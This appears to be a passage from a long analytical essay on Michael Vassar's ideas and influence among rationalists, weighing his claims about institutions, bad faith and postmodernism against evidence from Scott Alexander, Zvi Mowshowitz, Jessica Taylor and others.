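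Several details in the essay don't fit Vassar's account. He said the system Alexander faced seemed to have been designed on the fly to stop "him in particular", and that the hospital had used unqualified reviewers as a "Potemkin village". But the only person in the essay without the proper training is the woman in the research office who dealt with the board. The auditor discovered this, and people running a sham would probably not have written it up as an infraction. The audit also covered every study in the hospital. The auditor told Alexander that twenty-seven infractions was a fairly good result for a study of that size and that she had no intention of shutting him down.

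One way to separate the explanations is to see whether harmless research, which could not expose anybody's crimes, had the same trouble. Alexander's readers sent him a good deal of evidence, which he published in *Highlights From The Comments On My IRB Nightmare* (2017). A Canadian emergency doctor had helped with a study that only monitored the breathing and similar signs of patients with lung disease. The study required more than 300 pages of forms, and the team abandoned it after two years. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a researcher who wanted to swab people's skin to see how bacteria spread, and whose review board worried that the swabbing would give people AIDS.

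Other readers had an easy time. One reader waited five months for approval at the University of California, Berkeley, but five days when a start-up used a private board. A former grant administrator said there was "almost zero uniformity" between institutions, because most of the people interpreting the regulations had trained themselves. One would expect such variation from frightened officials working with unclear rules. Still, people with bad experiences are more likely to write in, and a board that obstructs everyone might obstruct an embarrassing study even more.

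The best test would compare embarrassing and harmless studies of similar risk before the same board. If the embarrassing ones took much longer or failed more often, Vassar would have a strong case. But there is no national database of proposed experiments, according to Simon Whitney, who wrote a book on these boards and commented on Astral Codex Ten. For now the evidence favours Alexander, and it counts especially against the idea that the hospital singled him out.

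Vassar is right, as Alexander also noticed, that some rules protect bad practice from scrutiny whether or not anybody intends it. Doctors could go on using the questionnaire for diagnosis without filling in an extra form, while anyone who wanted to check whether it worked faced two years of forms. If intention is beside the point, as Vassar said at one stage, the two men mostly agree. But he also said that being as unsuspicious as Alexander means being "willfully involved in a conspiracy". That makes disagreeing with him a kind of guilt, so no evidence from the hospital could count against his view.

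### Power among the insincere

Vassar uses "postmodernist" as another name for an extreme conflict theorist. Many scientists dismiss postmodern philosophy as deliberately obscure, and Greenberg said it read to him like poetry. Vassar replied that much of it is poetry but some of it is very precise. As he reads it, postmodern philosophy starts from the observation that people can make you believe false things through a mixture of lies and threats, and that often even they couldn't say how much is lies and how much is threats. It then explains how people rally around useful beliefs that they hold only half sincerely, and how power works among them. He thinks this describes everyone who has any power.

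He believes the writing began with people in double binds, who spoke plainly and found that everyone around them pretended not to understand. Later writers imitated the style, whether or not they had had the experience. He has recommended the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote about prisons and asylums, as essential reading on how modern institutions violate the principles that justify them. The hospital story seems to be an example, since the staff can all recite the purpose of ethical review but in practice need to know whom they must not upset.

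That is a reasonable use of Foucault, but treating conflict theorists in general as people who have given up on truth is much less reasonable. Marxists are the classic conflict theorists, and most of them think the facts are on their side. One of Alexander's critics told him that even if an expert is a paid shill, the first priority is still to prove the expert's claims wrong. Vassar also told Greenberg that postmodern writing predicts human behaviour much more reliably than social science does, but he did not offer a testable prediction.

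His most extreme claim is that the people he calls postmodernists do not think. He compared them to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020 that produced text by repeatedly predicting what came next. He said that someone writing an obscure academic paper mostly aims for the "central tendency" of papers by people with the same training and employer, and adds a few new thoughts at most. He then extended this to "regular people", who he said never do what Greenberg would call thinking. Greenberg found that very implausible, and Vassar said there was too little time to convince him.

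The comparison fits some academic papers and a lot of press releases, but it is wrong about most people. A mother who works out which of her children is lying about a broken window is comparing stories and drawing an inference, even if she has never heard those terms. The contrast is also out of date about machines. Language models in 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. They have had a lot of training that GPT-3 never had, but they still write one piece of text after another, so speaking or writing that way is no longer a reason to think someone isn't reasoning.

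### Schools and elites

Vassar thinks children first learn the official story at school, which is that courts and police try to apply the law impartially and that freedom of choice made modern society rich. He thinks those who believe it and assume that everyone else is merely confused tend to become libertarians, as he did as a boy, while people who move in high-status circles find it harder to keep believing that the rules work. Vassar told Greenberg that ordinary people in China, Christian countries and Muslim countries feel much the same about most things, though they often can't say so. The elites of those cultures feel very differently from one another, which he takes as a sign that they falsify their feelings to avoid being treated as heretics. He discussed education and elites again in a September 2025 interview with the podcast DemystifySci.

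He also cited economic pressure, telling Greenberg that by 2000 virtually everyone without a very specific and easily verified skill, such as a top surgeon's, had to falsify their whole picture of how the world works to keep a job that paid more than the median.

The surveys support him on education. WashU's *Free speech?*, a university summary of Gibson and Sutherland's research, reports that 27 percent of Americans without a high school diploma censor themselves, compared with 34 percent of high school graduates and 45 percent of people with at least some college. Gibson suggests that educated people know more about which opinions are unacceptable and are easier to punish for holding them. The pattern may be fairly new, since in 1987 people who kept quiet hardly differed from people who spoke up. But Gibson also found that social class made no difference. If people mainly kept quiet to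 protect well-paid jobs, those with more to lose should have been quieter.

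## What have other rationalists taken from him, and what do they dispute?

Vassar's influence is hard to trace because he has written little. People mostly picked up his ideas by talking to him, and a few of them wrote something down. One LessWrong reader says he was a major inspiration for Professor Quirrell, the brilliant and very cynical teacher in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. The best-documented example of his influence is a long series of posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, a former colleague at MetaMed.

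### Immoral Mazes

In the early 1980s the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at several large American companies. His book *Moral Mazes* (1988) describes managers whose work was so hard to judge that they came to think talk, luck and connections decided who got ahead. In his "Immoral Mazes" sequence, Mowshowitz tries to explain how companies get like this. The sequence ran from December 2019 to February 2020, according to LessWrong's *Moral Mazes* page.

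The explanation starts from perfect competition, in which businesses just break even, because those that lose money leave. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Mazes Sequence Summary* that leaving nearly always means losing something. A manager's contacts, status and knowledge of the company may be worth little anywhere else. If he would lose an amount E by quitting, competition can push his return from staying down to almost −E before he quits.

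Large companies have many more managers than promotions, and they assume everyone above a certain level is equally good at the actual work, so managers compete on how much they will sacrifice to get ahead. Someone who cares about his family or the product falls behind, which also makes him a poor ally, so the others avoid him. The winners promote people like themselves until devotion to the contest counts as a virtue. Mowshowitz thinks such companies eventually rot and new ones replace them, but that bailouts and regulation now slow this down. He advises founders to have few layers of management, and people stuck in such a company to quit even if it costs them a lot of money.

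In his *Mazes Sequence Roundup*, Mowshowitz thanks Vassar, Ben Hoffman and Sarah Constantin for prompting him to read Jackall and take him seriously. He lists Vassar among eight people who helped with editing, and thanks him separately for making sure he "didn't miss the important points". He does not credit Vassar with the theory in these acknowledgments. A LessWrong reader says he had heard the ideas in the sequence from Vassar himself, which may be true, but this is one person's recollection.

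Mowshowitz sounds most like Vassar when he says that self-interest is far from the whole explanation. He says there is also a mindset that "instinctively and unselfishly opposes everything of value" and does not believe in calculation, logic or reason at all. He admitted that he could not describe it without sounding crazy, and two years later he had still not published the post he had promised on it. A year after the sequence ended, Vassar said something similar to Greenberg on Clearer Thinking, describing an "ironic mode of discourse" in which numbers mean nothing and it is rude to check a claim.

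One reader objected that Mowshowitz had competition backwards, arguing that restaurants compete fiercely and are not mazes, while Google and Microsoft can tolerate office politics because patents and copyright protect them. Mowshowitz replied that he had meant competition between people inside an organisation, and had never proposed less competition between companies. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the reader's point still suggests that competition between companies is one of the better remedies. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found in 2007 that badly run firms were more common where competition was weak.

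Many other readers said their workplaces weren't mazes, even though they were big enough that they should have been. Mowshowitz answered that his readers tend to avoid working in mazes, that people who disagree are more likely to comment, and that people inside a maze instinctively fail to notice it. The first two are good reasons to distrust the sample, but the third would let him dismiss almost any contrary report from an employee. Without those reports, the theory rests largely on Jackall's interviews at a few companies forty years ago and on Mowshowitz's own jobs.

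Vassar's version is more extreme. Greenberg passed on a friend's guess that Google could lose 90 percent of its engineers with little effect on output. Vassar called this "beyond reasonable doubt" and said he was unsure only whether the figure was 90 or 99 percent. Twitter is a rough test. Elon Musk cut its staff by about 80 percent after buying it in 2022 and the site kept running, so a mature website probably can run on a small crew for a while. But keeping an existing site running is only part of what engineers do, and Vassar had no figures for the rest.

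Friends say he makes a related criticism of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good. By their account, he thinks its organisations put a layer of managers between donors and the people they want to help, and that the organisations' cost-effectiveness estimates are badly biased. He reportedly prefers to help people he knows something about, and early in the COVID-19 pandemic he worked on getting protective equipment to prisoners. This was a good choice, since prisoners could not keep their distance from one another. But donors who helped only people they knew something about would rarely buy a mosquito net for a child in Malawi, even though nets have been tested in large randomised trials.

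### Lessons, and the case for listening

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, an essay read aloud on the SSC Podcast (2019), Scott Alexander imagines a black box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and half as good as relativity. He argues that it would be the most valuable object in the world, because people could test each idea and keep the true ones. He thinks this would probably hold even at a success rate of 1 percent. His real examples are Isaac Newton, who spent half his time on Bible codes, and Linus Pauling, who thought vitamin C cured everything. Alexander argues that anyone who pursues outrageous ideas against all advice will sometimes be badly wrong, so we should judge thinkers by their best ideas rather than dismiss them for their worst.

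When the essay appeared on LessWrong, readers discussed whether it applied to Vassar. Someone asked what his best ideas were, and Constantin, who had worked at MetaMed, listed "valuable true things" she had learned from him. One was that most people, especially well-off ones, are far too afraid of social disapproval, so a person can succeed where others fail just by being braver. Another was that most real productivity comes from puttering with something fascinating, which may not look impressive at the time. She also listed the idea that good projects go undone because mistrustful people assume they are scams. The list also included the claim that evil exists, in the sense that some strategies, such as a maze, spread fast, wipe out their rivals and then destroy themselves.

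Wei Dai, a cryptographer, was only partly persuaded. He had spent a lot of time making encryption code a few percent faster, and was fairly sure that thinking about AI safety had been a better use of his time. He also asked why nobody had written these ideas up. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, had no clear sense that the ideas were especially good. He thought talking to Vassar could get people out of a rut but could also harm them.

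Alexander's argument depends on ideas being easy to test. If 0.1 percent of a person's ideas are true, it takes a thousand tests on average to find one. Listening is worthwhile if that idea is worth more than the effort of testing them all, as relativity would be. Constantin's point about bravery is easy to test, because a reader can try it next week. The claim that large numbers of officials are unconsciously coordinating to hide crimes is much harder to test, and someone who believes it in the meantime may fall out with honest colleagues. Alexander advised more caution with ideas that are untestable or could do social harm.

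Anna Salamon, who had by then co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, wrote in the same discussion that she used to make Alexander's argument about Vassar. When people complained that he had said something obviously fallacious, she encouraged them to keep listening. She now regretted it. She argued that a community also needs to know whose reasoning it can rely on without checking every step, and that ridiculing bad arguments helps it find out. She is right to separate this from whether someone is worth listening to, since a thinker can be interesting to talk to but unreliable on things one can't check.

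### Whether to assume good faith

Alexander's old blog had a rule that if a belief looks too stupid for anyone to hold, the reader has probably failed to understand it. He has also argued that civility works like a truce. Everyone considers somebody wicked, so people who fight dirty against opponents they consider wicked give everyone else permission to do the same.

Vassar told Greenberg that mistake theorists are "very easily manipulated" and try to protect others from manipulation without any idea of how it works. He said most other people believe they act unjustly almost all the time, and feel ashamed of it but live with it. A LessWrong reader reports that Vassar considers Hanlon's razor, the advice not to blame malice for what stupidity explains, wrong in nearly every case. That report is second-hand, but it fits what Vassar said about Alexander's blocked hospital study.

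Much of this dispute depends on how common bad faith is. Suppose 5 percent of people are acting in bad faith and someone can tell who is and who isn't with 90 percent accuracy. Out of a thousand people, he will rightly suspect 45 and wrongly suspect 95, so about two thirds of his suspects are innocent. If half of all people are acting in bad faith, only a tenth of his suspects are innocent. Alexander's rule makes sense if bad faith is rare and Vassar's makes sense if it is common, but Vassar has not shown that it is common.

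The risk of assuming good faith also varies. Reading an argument charitably does little harm, because the reader can check it whatever the author's motives. But when a charity keeps its accounts secret, donors have no way to check them, so it is sensible to ask for an audit without first deciding whether anyone is a crook.

Vassar seems to think the problem is worst in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most of these people lived. He told Greenberg that San Francisco was, as far as he could tell, the most conflict-theory place in the world. Someone who met him in Berlin reports that he put it more harshly, saying that anyone who spends more than two or three years in the Bay Area can no longer think straight because of pressure for political correctness. Vassar reportedly gave this as his reason for leaving.

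### Whether leaders must correct themselves in public

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes an early argument about criticising leaders in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Vassar, who was working with her at the time, commented on the strengths and weaknesses of various people's thinking, including that of both organisations' leaders. Salamon objected that he was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood Salamon to be worried that people who did not agree on a leader would have trouble getting anything done. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about bias, because Vassar was lowering people's opinions selectively.

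The objection about bias is fair, and somebody can correct the bias by pointing out what the critic left out. The objection as Taylor heard it is much worse, because even if an army needs its soldiers to think well of the general, a research group needs people who will notice if its leader is wrong about the end of the world.

Zack Davis has described a more public dispute in the memoirs he began posting in 2023. In late 2018, during an argument about transgender people, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that insisting on one meaning for a disputed word is not a defence of truth. Davis thought this contradicted Yudkowsky's teaching on LessWrong that some definitions describe the world better than others. Davis had a similar quarrel with Alexander over an essay on categories. Vassar was one of several friends who joined Davis in pressing Yudkowsky by email to correct what he had written.

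Yudkowsky published a clarification in 2020. The next year he argued more generally that it can be prudent, and harmless to the community, to agree publicly with a powerful side on points where one really does agree. Davis replies that a series of true statements can still mislead if the speaker leaves out every truth that would annoy that side.

Davis is right about that, and it matters more for someone who became famous by teaching people how to think. But nobody can correct every misleading impression, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say that a fight over gender would drive away readers he needed for his warnings about AI. He could have said openly that he was avoiding the subject, which would have driven away fewer readers than a fight and misled fewer people than silence.

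### The 2021 discussion

Taylor's October 2021 LessWrong post blamed secrecy and pressure to accept the leaders' views for harm to people around MIRI and CFAR. Alexander commented that she had left out important context. He wrote that she belonged to a circle around Vassar, and that Vassar taught people that ordinary society was hopelessly corrupt and that MIRI and CFAR were no better. Alexander thought this influence had caused much of the harm. He added that he did not dislike Vassar, who had been good for him.

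Readers mostly sided with Alexander. Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, records that her post fell from above 200 points to 61 while Alexander's comment reached 382. Davis, who had corresponded with Vassar for years, said the comment was unfair. Alexander had used the word "jailbreak" for what Vassar did to people's loyalties. Davis searched his emails from Vassar and did not find the word.

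Taylor's reply was sharper. It said that readers had been congratulating themselves on being saner than Leverage Research, a group whose members had feared that people were planting harmful ideas in one another's minds. Now, Taylor argued, the same readers were crediting Vassar with much the same power. Alexander agreed that this was awkward. He said that trusting adults to judge for themselves was a good first approximation but sometimes failed, as with cults, and that he would rather be somewhat inconsistent than force an answer too early. Hoffman said that people he knew who had not been brought up to go to college just found Vassar interesting to talk to.

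None of this shows whether Vassar caused people's problems. People who were already unhappy with MIRI had good reason to seek out its best-known critic, so some of them would have been in trouble whether or not he did any harm. The votes mainly show how much LessWrong users trusted Alexander.

### Is he a post-rationalist?

"Post-rationalist" is a loose label for people who came through the rationalist community and now reject some of its methods or assumptions. Vassar rejects one large assumption, that most disagreement is honest. He also recommends Foucault, and Constantin's list includes the lesson that the better kinds of yoga, meditation and acupuncture "do real things to the body and mind", a claim many post-rationalists would readily accept.

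But he has kept most of the methods. He complained that nobody at Google would do a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and he told Greenberg that "you basically can't do engineering without being a mistake theorist". He also told Greenberg that extreme mistake theory beats partial mistake theory, which seems odd given that he thinks mistake theorists are so easily fooled. Constantin also learned from him that people with coherent philosophies, even opposing ones, get more done together than either does with unprincipled moderates, which may explain his preference. He may think mistake theory is a good way to behave even though it describes most people badly.

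If so, the label "post-rationalist" mostly doesn't fit Vassar. He criticizes the rationalists for no longer reasoning once it began to hurt them socially, while a post-rationalist would be more likely to complain that they kept reasoning when they should have stopped.
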